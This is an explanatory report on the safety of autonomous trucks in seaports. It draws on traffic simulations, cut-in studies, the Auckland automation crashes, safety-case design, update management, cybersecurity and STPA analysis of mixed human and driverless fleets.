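Wang, Feofilova and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation of Mixed Traffic with Autonomous Vehicles in Seaports*, simulated a terminal connected to a city's roads, with 12 km of road and 78 junctions. They ran each of six fleet mixes six times with the same amount of traffic. The first mix had only human drivers, the second automated all the port's own vehicles, and the other four automated an increasing share of the visiting road vehicles.

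The simulation counted conflicts, meaning moments when two vehicles came close to colliding. One of the measures it used was time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. When one vehicle is following another:

time-to-collision = distance between them / closing speed

A truck 10 metres behind a lorry and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. Analysts commonly count an encounter as a conflict when the time-to-collision falls below 1.5 or 2 seconds.

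| Automated vehicles | All conflicts | Rear-end | Crossing | Mean time-to-collision (s) | Mean post-encroachment time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 70 | 12 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| All port vehicles | 72 | 55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Port vehicles and 25% of road vehicles | 76 | 57 | 17 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Port vehicles and 50% of road vehicles | 57 | 44 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Port vehicles and 75% of road vehicles | 55 | 36 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
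| All vehicles | 43 | 30 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Conflicts fell from 89 to 43, but no port can expect the full improvement soon, because every visiting lorry would have to drive itself. A port that automated only its own vehicles would match the second row, which has 19% fewer conflicts than the first. Crossing conflicts, such as a haulier pulling out in front of a truck at the end of a row, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the road layout and right-of-way rules, which were the same in every run.

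The fall in rear-end conflicts follows largely from the assumptions about driving. Wang and colleagues gave human drivers a speed of 30 to 40 km/h, a reaction time of 0.8 to 1.4 seconds and a gap setting of 1.5 seconds. Automated vehicles drove at 15 to 25 km/h, reacted in 0.1 seconds and had a gap setting of 0.8 seconds. Slow vehicles that react almost instantly rarely hit the one ahead, but the shorter gap leaves them less room when something goes wrong. Part of the improvement may come from the lower speed alone, and a port could get that part by slowing its human drivers.

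The average time-to-collision can also fall without any vehicles getting closer together, because the simulation averages only the conflicts it counts. If the 46 conflicts that disappeared had been mild, averaging 1.3 seconds, their removal alone would have lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.24 seconds, which could explain much of the fall.

Wang and colleagues argue that short times between automated vehicles may show tight coordination rather than danger, and that analysts need new thresholds for them. This is plausible for two trucks under the same control system, but 0.24 seconds is very short. With the assumed reaction time and braking, a truck could brake in time only if it was closing at less than about 1 m/s. A truck that took half a second to start braking would hit the vehicle ahead before its brakes took effect, unless that vehicle moved away. The human drivers' average of 0.80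 seconds is also doubtful, because it is no longer than the fastest human reaction time in the model. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing fleets than for predicting how close real trucks will get.

The model included only vehicles, so its results don't show whether stevedores or mechanics would be safer. The simulated drivers also followed fixed rules, whereas real hauliers can learn from experience that an automated vehicle will give way.

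### Cutting in front of a truck that always stops

Suppose a haulier can save s seconds by pulling out now. If p is the chance that the approaching truck won't stop, and C is the cost of a collision expressed in seconds of the driver's time, pulling out appears worthwhile when:

s > p × C

Most people wait for an approaching human driver because a collision, though unlikely, would do enormous harm. A haulier who believes that a driverless truck always stops sees no risk of a collision, so saving even one second is reason enough to go first. The researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to predict that people would widely exploit vehicles that always yield, as Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) explain in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. An earlier paper, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), called this "bullying" and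 tested a way for self-driving cars to punish it.

If enough people step in front of a truck because they know it will stop, it hardly moves. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a proposed remedy: the vehicle usually gives way but always has a small chance of carrying on, so people can't be sure it will stop and sometimes let it pass. Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of a small vehicle 20 times. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle in the rest.

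The vehicle was limited to 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take small steps so that they walked slowly too. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, avoiding a collision or near miss was worth only three seconds of their time. People would normally value avoiding a real collision far more, but here a passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment. That passenger made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians involved later said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. These were only three cases in 540 crossings, but they show how knowing about a safeguard can encourage people to take more risks.

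A port can't use this remedy with a loaded truck, because even a small chance of the truck carrying on would eventually kill someone. Soni and Fox suggest that an uncomfortably close approach could replace the threat of a collision, but a 40-tonne truck on wet concrete can't safely get that close to people.

The best field evidence comes from American roads. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of a human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven vehicles. The difference remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds. However, 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% of those in front of human-driven vehicles.

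As Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge, drivers may have left shorter gaps because they correctly judged that Waymo cars brake reliably, so the gaps don't prove that drivers were exploiting the cars' caution. In 91% of the cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't shrinking at that moment. Pulling into a row ahead of an autonomous truck is more dangerous, because the haulier may soon stop to wait for the crane.

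Experiments with drivers have had mixed results. According to *In the driver's mind* (2024), two studies found that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles, but participants in both had been told how the vehicles behaved. Studies in which participants were not told this found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking. People's beliefs about the vehicle may therefore matter more than the absence of a driver. Hauliers who come to Felixstowe every week can form such beliefs from their own experience.

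Human drivers probably exploit driverless trucks in ports to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Unlike public road authorities, ports know who is driving each lorry and can refuse entry to repeat offenders. Each driverless truck could record when a lorry cuts in and how hard the truck has to brake, which would show whether drivers follow the port's rules on giving way and overtaking. If lorries cut in at the same junction every day, the cause is probably a long wait or a poor view, and a traffic light there would help more than sending drivers warning letters.

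### No driver to make eye contact with

Someone about to cross in front of a tractor often looks at its driver. A nod tells them that the driver has noticed them and will wait. Eye contact has never been reliable, because people can't see into a cab at night or in fog, and a driver can look towards someone without noticing them. But a driverless truck has nobody to nod, or to wind down the window and say where it is going. The truck may not respond to a stevedore's raised hand either, unless its software can recognise the gesture.

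A truck can fairly easily show what it is about to do. Felixstowe's trucks have beacons as well as the LED panels that show their direction and turns. A panel could also show that a truck is stopping, waiting for a crane or about to set off. The word "stopped" should appear only when the wheels have stopped turning, because the truck may keep moving for some time after the driving software signals it to stop.

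Showing people that the truck has detected them is harder. Suppose a light comes on whenever the truck detects someone. If two lashers are waiting to cross and a container hides one of them from the truck, both will see the light and assume the truck has detected them. A light that pointed at the detected person would be clearer but hard to see in bright sunshine. Until somebody solves this problem, workers should never treat a light as proof that a truck has detected them.

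Che and colleagues recommend displays that show pedestrians when a truck is giving way. These can help if they show only what the truck is doing. A "walk" sign would be dangerous because a lorry could be coming the other way. Che and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who repeatedly see countdown timers learn to step out earlier, sometimes without properly checking the traffic.

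Warning sounds can reach people who are facing away or standing behind a container, which matters with electric trucks because they are quiet at low speed. But quays are noisy, many workers wear ear protection, and people would soon ignore a fleet of trucks that beeped all day. Trucks should therefore sound warnings only when setting off, reversing or approaching a blind corner. Lights and loudspeakers can fail, so workers need to know that a dark, silent truck may still move.

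### What to teach people

HSENI advises ports to explain their safety measures clearly to everyone who works in an area or passes through it. According to WorldCargo News, Felixstowe's operator said its training before the quayside launch gave all employees and visitors a "full and comprehensive understanding" of the safety rules. That standard would be hard to meet for a haulier who comes twice a year. A port could check drivers' understanding by asking them two or three questions in their own language before the gate opens.

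Training can backfire if it makes the trucks sound infallible. The Port of Felixstowe tells hauliers about the trucks' emergency stop, advanced sensors and 2 cm navigation accuracy, but doesn't describe when a truck might fail to detect someone. The two experiments suggest that drivers take shorter gaps when they know how an automated vehicle behaves, so this information could encourage them to pull out in front of a truck. It would be safer to tell them that the truck may not detect them and may need more than 20 metres to stop from its top speed.

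Che and colleagues recommend teaching port workers about the trucks' blind zones and the danger of hurrying. A demonstration would probably work better than a slide. Trainees could watch a screen showing what a parked truck detects while a colleague crouches by a wheel or steps out from behind a container. Employees who work near the trucks every day also need to know what the lights mean, where the emergency stop buttons are and, through practice, how to use them.

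Persuading people to like the technology is probably not enough to make them safer. Sherry and Ratner (2025), in *The Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Safety and Safety Culture*, surveyed and interviewed American lorry drivers, dockworkers and others in freight. They found no significant link between a positive view of the technology and safe behaviour. A port should therefore judge its training by what people do in the yard. It could use the trucks' logs to calculate post-encroachment times for real crossings and see whether people leave more room after a course and whether the improvement lasts.

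### Consultation and Unite's concerns

Lashers and mechanics know things a digital map doesn't show, such as which gap between the stacks workers use as a short cut to the canteen. If the port routes trucks past that gap, a sign may not stop people using it. Cracknell advises ports to involve employees and unions early and to invest in retraining, because jobs such as remote operator and fleet supervisor will become more important. Early consultation also costs less, since a route is easier to change on a drawing than once trucks are using it.

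In Britain, employers who recognise a union must consult its safety representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology. They don't need the union's agreement, so British dockworkers have less power over new trucks than American dockworkers, whose contract sends staffing disputes to arbitration. The port's duty to consult its own employees doesn't cover visiting hauliers, who work for other firms, so the port would have to ask for their views separately.

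Unite, the union representing workers at Felixstowe, said in September 2025 that it had raised "a number of safety concerns" and that the employer had responded. According to Truck & Driver's *Port of Felixstowe doubles down on autonomous trucks* (2025), the union added that talks were continuing and that it would monitor the situation very carefully. It also said there were "unanswered questions" about the effect on workers. Its statement didn't describe the safety concerns or the employer's response.

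The port told the BBC that adding automated vehicles would put no jobs at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the supplier's claim that one truck does the work of four drivers, unless the port expects to handle more containers or not to replace drivers who leave. The port's chief executive, Clemence Cheng, has called safety its first priority, according to Multimodal. *Port of Felixstowe expands automation but silent on jobs* reports that when a local news site later asked about job losses, consultation, cost and any safety incidents involving the first 34 trucks, the port took nearly a month to reply and declined to comment.

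A port should take a union's safety concerns seriously rather than dismiss them as a way of protecting jobs. Sherry and Ratner found that drivers who thought on-board technology improved safety were more likely than others to worry about losing work. Workers can hold both views, and a port can deal with them separately. Che and colleagues recommend letting workers report hazards without fear of punishment and giving supervisors the power to suspend unsafe work. Workers will be less willing to report near misses if managers use the trucks' recordings to discipline them, so the port and the union should agree in advance who may see the recordings and for what purpose.

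The port could answer the question about safety incidents without revealing anything commercially sensitive by publishing the number of collisions, injuries and emergency stops since quayside work began in April 2024, along with the hours the trucks have driven. Unite could then compare those figures with what its members report from the quay.

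## Showing that growing and changing fleets are safe

A port's accident figures describe the fleet it had when it collected them. A year later, it may have three times as many trucks running newer versions of the software. Felixstowe had 34 trucks at work in November 2025, and its July 2026 order takes the fleet to 100, according to Logistics Manager's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet* (2026). So besides a good safety record, a port needs reasons to believe its trucks will still be safe after each change. Ports of Auckland in New Zealand tried to automate a working terminal without such reasons and eventually gave up.

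### Two crashes in Auckland

In 2016 Ports of Auckland decided to automate part of its container terminal while ships kept using it. The port compared the job to "having heart surgery while you're playing tennis" in a statement carried in AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation*. The port bought 27 automated straddle carriers, tall machines that drive over a container, lift it and carry it between their legs. Each weighs 70 tonnes, or more than 100 with a full container, according to RNZ's *Auckland port's controversial automation system paused after another crash* (2021). The automated machines worked in the north of the terminal and human drivers worked in the south.

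The machines began serving ships in September 2020, and one of them crashed one weekend that November. In the first account, published in RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, port spokesperson Matt Ball said a control system had become overloaded and the machine had gone straight on instead of turning left, crossed a low retaining wall, hit a container and stopped. The port took all 27 machines out of service and notified the national safety regulator, WorkSafe New Zealand.

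Later accounts differ. Scoop's *Common sense and international solidarity prevail* gives the union version, that the machine lost control and slammed into a stack of others. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth, Smith and Hendren, 2023), a report for the International Transport Workers' Federation, says in one place that it fell over and in another that it toppled over the barrier and hit a container. Whether the machine fell matters because a tall machine that falls can hit someone well to the side of its path. The port's account is the most detailed, but a spokesperson gave it within days of the crash, while the port was still investigating.

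Ball said nobody had been in danger, because a geofence would stop any machine from leaving the enclosure. The geofence ran on a separate system from the driving software, and the port had tested it more thoroughly than that software. That is good design, but Ball did not say that the geofence had stopped this machine. If the container stood well inside the enclosure, the crash showed that the driving software could fail but did not test the geofence.

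At about 3 a.m. on 17 June 2021, a software fault caused a straddle carrier to drive the container it was carrying into a stacked one. Nobody was hurt. Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports that the port again credited the geofence with keeping people safe, but said that a repeat could put people at risk. The port therefore suspended automated work, apart from testing in a smaller area. Both statements can be true if, for example, a machine inside the geofence could knock a container off a stack and over the boundary, because the geofence restricts only the machine's movement.

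In the Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Automation project at Ports of Auckland requires intervention* (2021), the union's national secretary, Craig Harrison, said the shutdown was the right decision and management should now consider abandoning the project or scaling it back. A year later, a new board abandoned it and wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for software and guidance equipment. According to Port Strategy's *Auckland pulls plug on automation*, the board's reasons were continuing delays, poor performance and a lack of confidence in the timetable and cost. The cancellation is therefore evidence that the system didn't work well enough, not that it was too dangerous to run.

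Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, then reviewed how the port had managed the project. He found that the port had bought the automation software without adequate performance guarantees and had accepted the risk of connecting it to its own systems, NZ Herald reported. Senior managers' concerns never reached the board. Binns considered the missing analysis of IT risks the most significant fault in the business case, according to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022).

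The finding most relevant to safety comes from Binns, whom Haworth and colleagues quote as saying that the port changed vital criteria in the acceptance tests, which made them easier to pass, and that the review could not identify why. The port may have had a sensible reason, but without a record of it nobody could tell whether a pass still meant what the board thought it did. Binns did not rule on whether the port was right to end the project, and Forkliftaction's *Lessons from automation failure* reports that former directors still thought the decision was wrong.

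### What accident records leave out

Three workers died at the port between 2018 and 2022, and Haworth and colleagues say that automated machines did not directly cause any of the deaths. They argue that the project still made the port more dangerous, because managers pushed human drivers to make up for the slow automated side. Injuries requiring time off work tripled between 2018 and 2021, which fits that argument. But the first death happened in August 2018, two years before an automated carrier served a ship, so the slow machines can't explain it. Construction for the project had already reduced the terminal's capacity by then and may have added to the pressure on drivers.

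In that accident, a straddle carrier with a human driver tipped onto its side during a U-turn. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality* explains that an alarm sounded when drivers cornered too fast, and that the port had not put safe procedures in place despite a worryingly high number of alarms. A speed limit in software would have prevented many of those fast turns. But a port that ignores alarms from vehicles with human drivers could just as easily ignore the logs of its driverless trucks.

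Driverless vehicles have killed and injured people elsewhere. CDC's *Fatality Narrative* describes how a 45-year-old worker at an American water bottling company died in December 2015 when the raised forks of a laser-guided vehicle, a driverless forklift, came down on the worker. According to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*, the vehicles had sensors to detect people and objects, and they stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstruction. Removing obstructions this way regularly brings people close to a vehicle that is ready to move again.

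In June 2021, someone working on an AGV in the United States broke a leg when a second AGV's forks struck them. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* draws on a federal record and lists the location as "not established", so the accident could have happened in a factory, a warehouse or a port.

Port records can be just as hard to use. The Dutch government's *Bijlage 6 bij besluit op Wob verzoek over ingediende meldingsformulieren* (Rijksoverheid, 2020) includes an accident notice from Rotterdam World Gateway, a container terminal. The notice gives the time of the accident, 17:05 on 24 September 2019, and names the employer, a lashing company, but these details don't show whether a vehicle was involved, let alone a driverless one. Such records therefore can't establish that this was an AGV accident or that AGVs have never hurt anyone in a port. Regulators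 could largely solve the problem by asking on the accident form whether a vehicle was driving itself and which software version it was running.

### What goes into a safety case

Three months before the June 2021 crash, Auckland Council received an independent safety review of the port from CHASNZ, a New Zealand construction safety body. The reviewers were impressed by the automation team's approach and saw that it had built in a number of safety controls. But their *POAL independent health and safety review* found that the project was "unable to make a robust safety case" for developing and running the machines.

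A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A list of sensors and tests doesn't amount to one, because it leaves the reader to work out what they prove. The argument starts with a claim narrow enough to check, such as "these 34 trucks, with this software, can serve these four cranes at up to 20 km/h while stevedores work at a protected station". It then divides that into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. A useful safety case also states what would prove a claim wrong:

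| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A truck stops before it reaches anyone in its path | Braking tests with a full load on wet ground, and trials with dummies at blind corners | A longer stopping distance than in the tests, or a log that shows a missed person |
| Trucks stay out of a closed row | Tests with lost messages, software restarts and outdated maps | Any truck entering a closed row, even an empty one |
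| Supervisors can handle the calls | Waiting times in the busiest hours, and correct answers to test requests | Longer waits, or more trucks per supervisor |
| The latest update has not weakened any of this | The same tests repeated on the new version | A new kind of stop or near miss |

Someone who isn't responsible for the project's timetable should look for weaknesses in the safety work. CHASNZ advised Auckland's board to demand evidence that competent professionals had done that work. The board had already received outside reviews from KPMG, but these were limited in scope and not technical. Another specialist had started a bow-tie analysis, which uses a diagram to show a dangerous event between its causes and its consequences. The analysis was useful but unfinished and fairly general.

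The port sensibly set four conditions for extending automation to the whole terminal: a completed safety assurance review, agreed levels of productivity and software stability, and staff who were ready. It refused to name a starting date until it had met them. A port would do better to set such conditions before the first driverless machine carries a customer's container.

Introducing trucks in phases gives a port evidence about whether a growing fleet is safe. Felixstowe's four quayside phases, each on predesignated routes, are a natural way to organise that evidence. Before each phase, the port should write down which assumptions the phase will test and which results would allow the next one. If the safety case assumes that a truck meets someone on foot twice an hour and the logs show ten encounters an hour, the next phase should wait until somebody has revised the safety case. The port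 should also decide in advance which results would send it back a phase. Otherwise, managers who have already promised customers more capacity will have to make that decision under pressure.

A safety claim should state the fleet size, because the number of possible encounters between trucks grows faster than the number of trucks. A fleet of 34 has 561 possible pairs that could meet, while a fleet of 100 has 4,950, almost nine times as many. The San Francisco power cut showed that Waymo's confirmation requests no longer suited a larger fleet. A port can look for the same problem by listing every procedure that needs a person, a radio channel or a parking space, and working out what would happen if three times as many trucks needed it.

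### How little a clean record proves

Suppose serious accidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in n hours is exp(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without a serious accident:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

If 34 trucks each drive 6,000 hours in a year without a serious accident, n is 204,000. The true rate could still be as high as one serious accident in 68,000 hours, or three a year for that fleet. For a fleet of any size, a year without one can't rule out an average of three a year. If there is a single accident, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

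A port can't run its trucks for long enough to show statistically that they rarely kill people. The low estimate of the death rate in British docks, 3 per 100,000 workers a year, is about one death in 60 million hours of work. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks kill people less often than that per hour of driving, a port would need 180 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 trucks 300 years. An hour of driving and an hour of dock work aren't really comparable, but no reasonable adjustment would reduce that to a few years.

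The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same. If the supplier changes the software every three months, 100 trucks collect only 150,000 hours on each version, enough to show a rate below one in 50,000 hours. Earlier hours still count for the parts that didn't change, such as the brakes, but the supplier has to show that the update left those parts alone. The hours should also match the conditions of use, because even a million hours on dry summer days provide very little evidence about safety in January fog.

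Ports can learn faster from events that happen more often than injuries. Auckland's automated yard handled about 50,000 containers in its first nine months. In that time, one machine missed its turn and, according to the union, another tipped over a stack. That is one known failure per 25,000 containers, which is frequent enough for a port to notice whether failures are becoming rarer. Emergency braking near people is even more common. If a fleet recorded 40 such events in one period and 20 in the next, with the same hours and traffic, chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in 70 comparisons.

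These counts are useful only if near misses and injuries have similar causes. A supplier could halve the number of hard stops by making the trucks less sensitive, and the lower count would look like progress. Someone therefore has to watch a sample of the recordings, including some from periods when the truck logged nothing unusual. Simulation can test cases that are too dangerous or rare to stage, but its results depend on its assumptions, as the seaport traffic simulation showed.

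### Several suppliers in one yard

A port that buys from two or three suppliers can negotiate better prices and doesn't lose its whole fleet when one model has a fault. But using several suppliers weakens the safeguards the trucks share, especially the fleet management system's reservations and the zone stop. Five connected systems have up to ten links between them, and each supplier may test its own product thoroughly without testing any of the links.

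Suppose one supplier's trucks report the position of the back of the trailer and another's report the front of the tractor. If the fleet management system treats every report as the position of the back, it will release up to 16 metres of road while a truck from the second supplier is still on it. Both suppliers' trucks are working properly, and neither supplier would find the mistake by testing only its own trucks. A command to pause can also go wrong if one truck brakes at once and another drives on to the end of its reserved road.

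Auckland's project combined equipment and software from several companies, and the contract left the port with the risk that the parts wouldn't work together. A port can accept that risk if it has engineers who can manage it. If not, it should pay one company to take responsibility for the whole system and give that company the authority to refuse a component.

Hyundai Rotem and the Dutch company VDL supplied AGVs for Dongwon's new terminal in Busan, South Korea. World Cargo News' *Full automation for Dongwon* (2024) reports that the AGVs went through a trial in a digital twin, a software copy of the terminal made by another company. Such a trial is good for finding lost messages, traffic jams and misread positions, because testers can run thousands of jobs without moving a container. It reveals much less about the effects of a wet brake or a reflection from a steel wall, because the twin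 includes only the effects its makers thought of. A mixed fleet should also have a trial with real trucks from each supplier, in which somebody cuts the radio link and presses the zone stop.

### Driving software that learns from examples

Learned driving software weakens the protective stop, because nobody can list in advance the people it will fail to detect. Its makers can still assure it, but they have to specify what it must detect, show that the training data covers those cases, test it on data not used in training, and watch for unfamiliar scenes once it is in use. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from December 2024, sets out such a process for AI in road vehicles. A port could use this process, although it wasn't written for terminal tractors.

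Coverage is the hard part, since a port supplier may have few recordings of lashers, safety harnesses or people carrying long rods. One way to estimate what is missing goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

Suppose engineers sort 2,000 recorded encounters with people into kinds, such as "crouching beside a wheel", and 30 kinds appear only once. About 1.5% of future encounters will be of a kind they have never recorded, which is more than one a day if there are 100 encounters a day. This estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the kinds, and the network won't necessarily miss a person in a new kind of encounter. But a port still has reason to keep its fleet small until new kinds become rare.

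The simple stopping channel is needed however good the coverage is. If that channel works independently of the network, the safety case only has to show that the truck will stop when the network fails to recognise someone, not that the network recognises everybody. The remaining risk is to people whom neither channel detects, such as someone lying below the scanner's beam, so trials should concentrate on these cases.

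The EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions that depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system of such a machine must also not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while it is learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year in case an authority asks for it.

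It is still unclear whether these rules cover a network that stopped learning at the factory. The text gives some support for excluding one, because manufacturers must consider how a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve after sale, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. But legislators wanted outside assessment partly because machine-learning systems are opaque and depend on data, and a frozen network is as opaque as one that continues to learn. Without waiting for this to be settled, a port can require outside assessment of any learned component that can prevent or delay a stop, and can forbid trucks to learn while in service.

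### Updates after approval

An update can undermine any safeguard that relies on software, including those the developers didn't intend to change. After the November 2020 crash, Auckland's port updated the software within days and expected to decide on a restart soon afterwards. Seven months later, another software fault caused the June crash. The two faults may have been unrelated. But a quick repair shows only that the earlier fault is fixed, so the port also needs to repeat the tests the machine passed before.

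In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one rule and show that the others are intact. Retraining a neural network changes its internal numbers throughout, so training it on more pictures of people in rain may make it slightly worse at recognising people at night. An overall score can hide this, because the average can still go up when detection improves in 95% of cases and gets much worse in the 5% that involve people crouching. Each kind of person and condition therefore needs its own pass mark.

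A cautious supplier first runs the new version in shadow mode, in which it receives the sensor data and makes decisions but doesn't control the truck. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the old version and examine every disagreement about a person. The new version then drives a few trucks before the rest. This trial catches common faults but not rare ones. Five trucks driving 200 hours each without trouble give 1,000 hours of evidence, which isn't enough to rule out a fault that occurs once every 333 hours. In a fleet of 100, a fault that frequent would occur 1,800 times a year.

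Older trucks need separate trials. Felixstowe's supplier plans to retrofit improvements from the newer trucks to the older ones, which may have different sensors or brakes. Software written for a shorter stopping distance than an older truck can manage would make that truck unsafe, even if it improved the newer ones.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and the record of safety software versions must go back five years. If an outside body approved the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. A change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates enough extra danger to need new protective devices. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Updates that the manufacturer planned don't count, however much they change,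 so a port should keep the right to refuse an update. In Britain, where the Regulation doesn't apply, the purchase contract has to cover all of this.

Delaying updates for too long is also dangerous because some close security holes or correct known errors. The port needs a slow route for improvements and a fast one for urgent repairs. The fast route limits the trucks to lower speeds or fewer rows until the full tests are finished.

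### Planning for throughput

Planning software is easy to leave out of a safety case because it rarely controls a brake. The Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Latest Ports of Auckland automation bungle* (2021) describes an incident that the union blamed on a fundamental fault in the yard stacking programme. An automated straddle carrier put a 40-foot refrigerated container on top of a 20-foot one, where the weight of its cooling motor kept it balanced. The machine then returned and placed another 40-foot container on top. When it let go, the stack tipped and jammed beneath the machine. The fault is the union's inference, but the machine seems to have roughly followed its instructions. Better person detection would not have helped anyone standing beside the stack.

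More often, a planner makes danger more likely by removing slack. Suppose it sends two vehicles through a crossing five seconds apart, and each vehicle's arrival time varies around the plan with a standard deviation of one second. They will arrive in the wrong order about once in 5,000 crossings. If the planner cuts the interval to two seconds to save time, this will happen about once in 13 crossings. Reservations should still keep two autonomous trucks apart, but they will have to do so nearly 400 times as often. If one of the vehicles is a visiting lorry, the last safeguard is the truck's brakes.

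If planning software learns from results and its score counts only containers moved, it will favour short intervals, busy rows and quick restarts, even if nobody asks for them. A penalty for near misses helps, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it. Speed caps, closed rows and minimum gaps should therefore be fixed limits in a separate system that the software can't change. The same applies to human planners and to managers who pay drivers by the container.

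### Cyberattack

Most safety calculations assume that two independent safeguards rarely fail together, but an attacker can deliberately disable both. Someone who gets into the fleet management system could cancel a row closure, send false positions to the supervisor's screen and block the stop command within a few seconds. Attacks that aren't aimed at trucks can also disrupt a port. In July 2023, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, halted container handling at the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days.

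Geofences, reservations, zone stops and remote supervision are the safeguards most at risk, because they depend on messages. Safeguards inside the truck are better protected, provided nobody can rewrite them over the network. A scanner wired to the brakes through a safety controller will stop the truck whatever command the fleet management system sends. This is another reason to keep the emergency stop separate from the driving software. Satellite signals also need a cross-check, because an attacker with a transmitter can imitate them and shift a truck's measured position without breaking into its computers.

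The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to create danger. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software, and the machine must collect evidence when someone changes that software. A truck should accept only updates with the supplier's digital signature, and each truck should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts one key can't control the whole fleet. These measures don't help if someone breaks into the supplier's signing system, so the port should keep control over installing updates.

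Stopping is the natural response to an attack, but it also means that an attacker can halt every truck and close a port just by jamming the radio link. A port has to accept this, because trucks that kept driving without supervision would be worse. It can reduce the damage by practising how to clear the trucks by hand, one emergency route at a time, with the network switched off.

### One unsafe command, traced through a port

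Checking each source of complexity separately can miss accidents in which several combine and nothing breaks. Analysts can look for these using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They first decide what must not happen, such as a truck hitting a mechanic. They then draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it is not given, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

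Take the command "drive through lane 12", given to a truck while a mechanic is kneeling in that lane. It could come about like this:

1. The port adds a lane at one end of the yard, and a map update renumbers the others. The old lane 12 becomes lane 13.
2. One supplier's trucks load the new map. A truck from another supplier is charging and misses it.
3. A mechanic goes to a breakdown in the new lane 13. The supervisor closes that lane correctly, and staff put barriers at both ends.
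4. The fleet management system sends the second supplier's truck through lane 12, which is open. On the truck's old map, lane 12 is where the mechanic is working.
5. The truck stops at the barrier and asks for help. It reports that it is in lane 12, so the supervisor's screen shows a barrier in an open lane.
6. The supervisor assumes that somebody forgot to remove the barrier, finds a gap beside it on the video, and approves a way round.
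7. The truck creeps into the lane. The mechanic now depends on its person detection, which is at its weakest with someone low down behind a wheel.

Every part worked as designed, so a performance level for the brakes or the scanner, which measures how often parts fail, would not help find this accident. STPA turns each step of the accident into a requirement. A truck must refuse any order based on a different map version. It must report its coordinates as well as a lane number, so that the fleet management system can detect a mismatch. Map updates must wait until no lane is closed. Nobody may approve a way round a barrier without speaking to the person responsible for it. A port can test the first requirement in ten minutes by loading an old map into one truck.

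STPA produces no probabilities, so a team can't use it to decide which of two hundred dangerous commands to deal with first. The results also depend on who takes part. Software engineers would probably think of the map version, while a mechanic is more likely to know that the barriers leave a gap. For Auckland, CHASNZ suggested a hazard and operability study, an older method in which a team goes through a process asking what happens if there is more, less or none of something. Either method would have been considerably better than an unfinished bow-tie.

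### More human control, or less

Haworth and colleagues argue for keeping people at the controls. They quote Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on Auckland's automated machines, who says a driver can judge gusts of wind and tell from the equipment when something is about to go wrong: "Many a time I've heard a sound and stopped." This kind of experience is valuable because no one can specify in advance every strange noise a sensor should detect. Williams also reported movements that nobody had programmed, and considered the testing too weak to give much assurance.

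Haworth and colleagues also want public authorities to be able to block or suspend automation that endangers people, and ports to update their risk assessments once the machines are working. Their sponsor represents dockworkers and has an interest in keeping drivers, but the case for these proposals doesn't depend on that interest, because a fleet whose software changes every few months needs someone with the authority to stop it between changes.

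The opposing argument is that people make mistakes too, and that every extra intervention is another chance to make one. Auckland's drivers repeatedly set off tip alarms before one of them died. The AGV worker who broke a leg was working on one vehicle when another arrived. In the lane 12 example, the truck had stopped safely at the barrier before a person sent it on.

Simple arithmetic helps to locate the point at which a human check stops being worthwhile. Let u be the share of a truck's proposed manoeuvres that are unsafe, c the share of those that the supervisor refuses, and e the share of requests in which the supervisor creates a new danger, for example by selecting the wrong truck. The check makes the port safer when:

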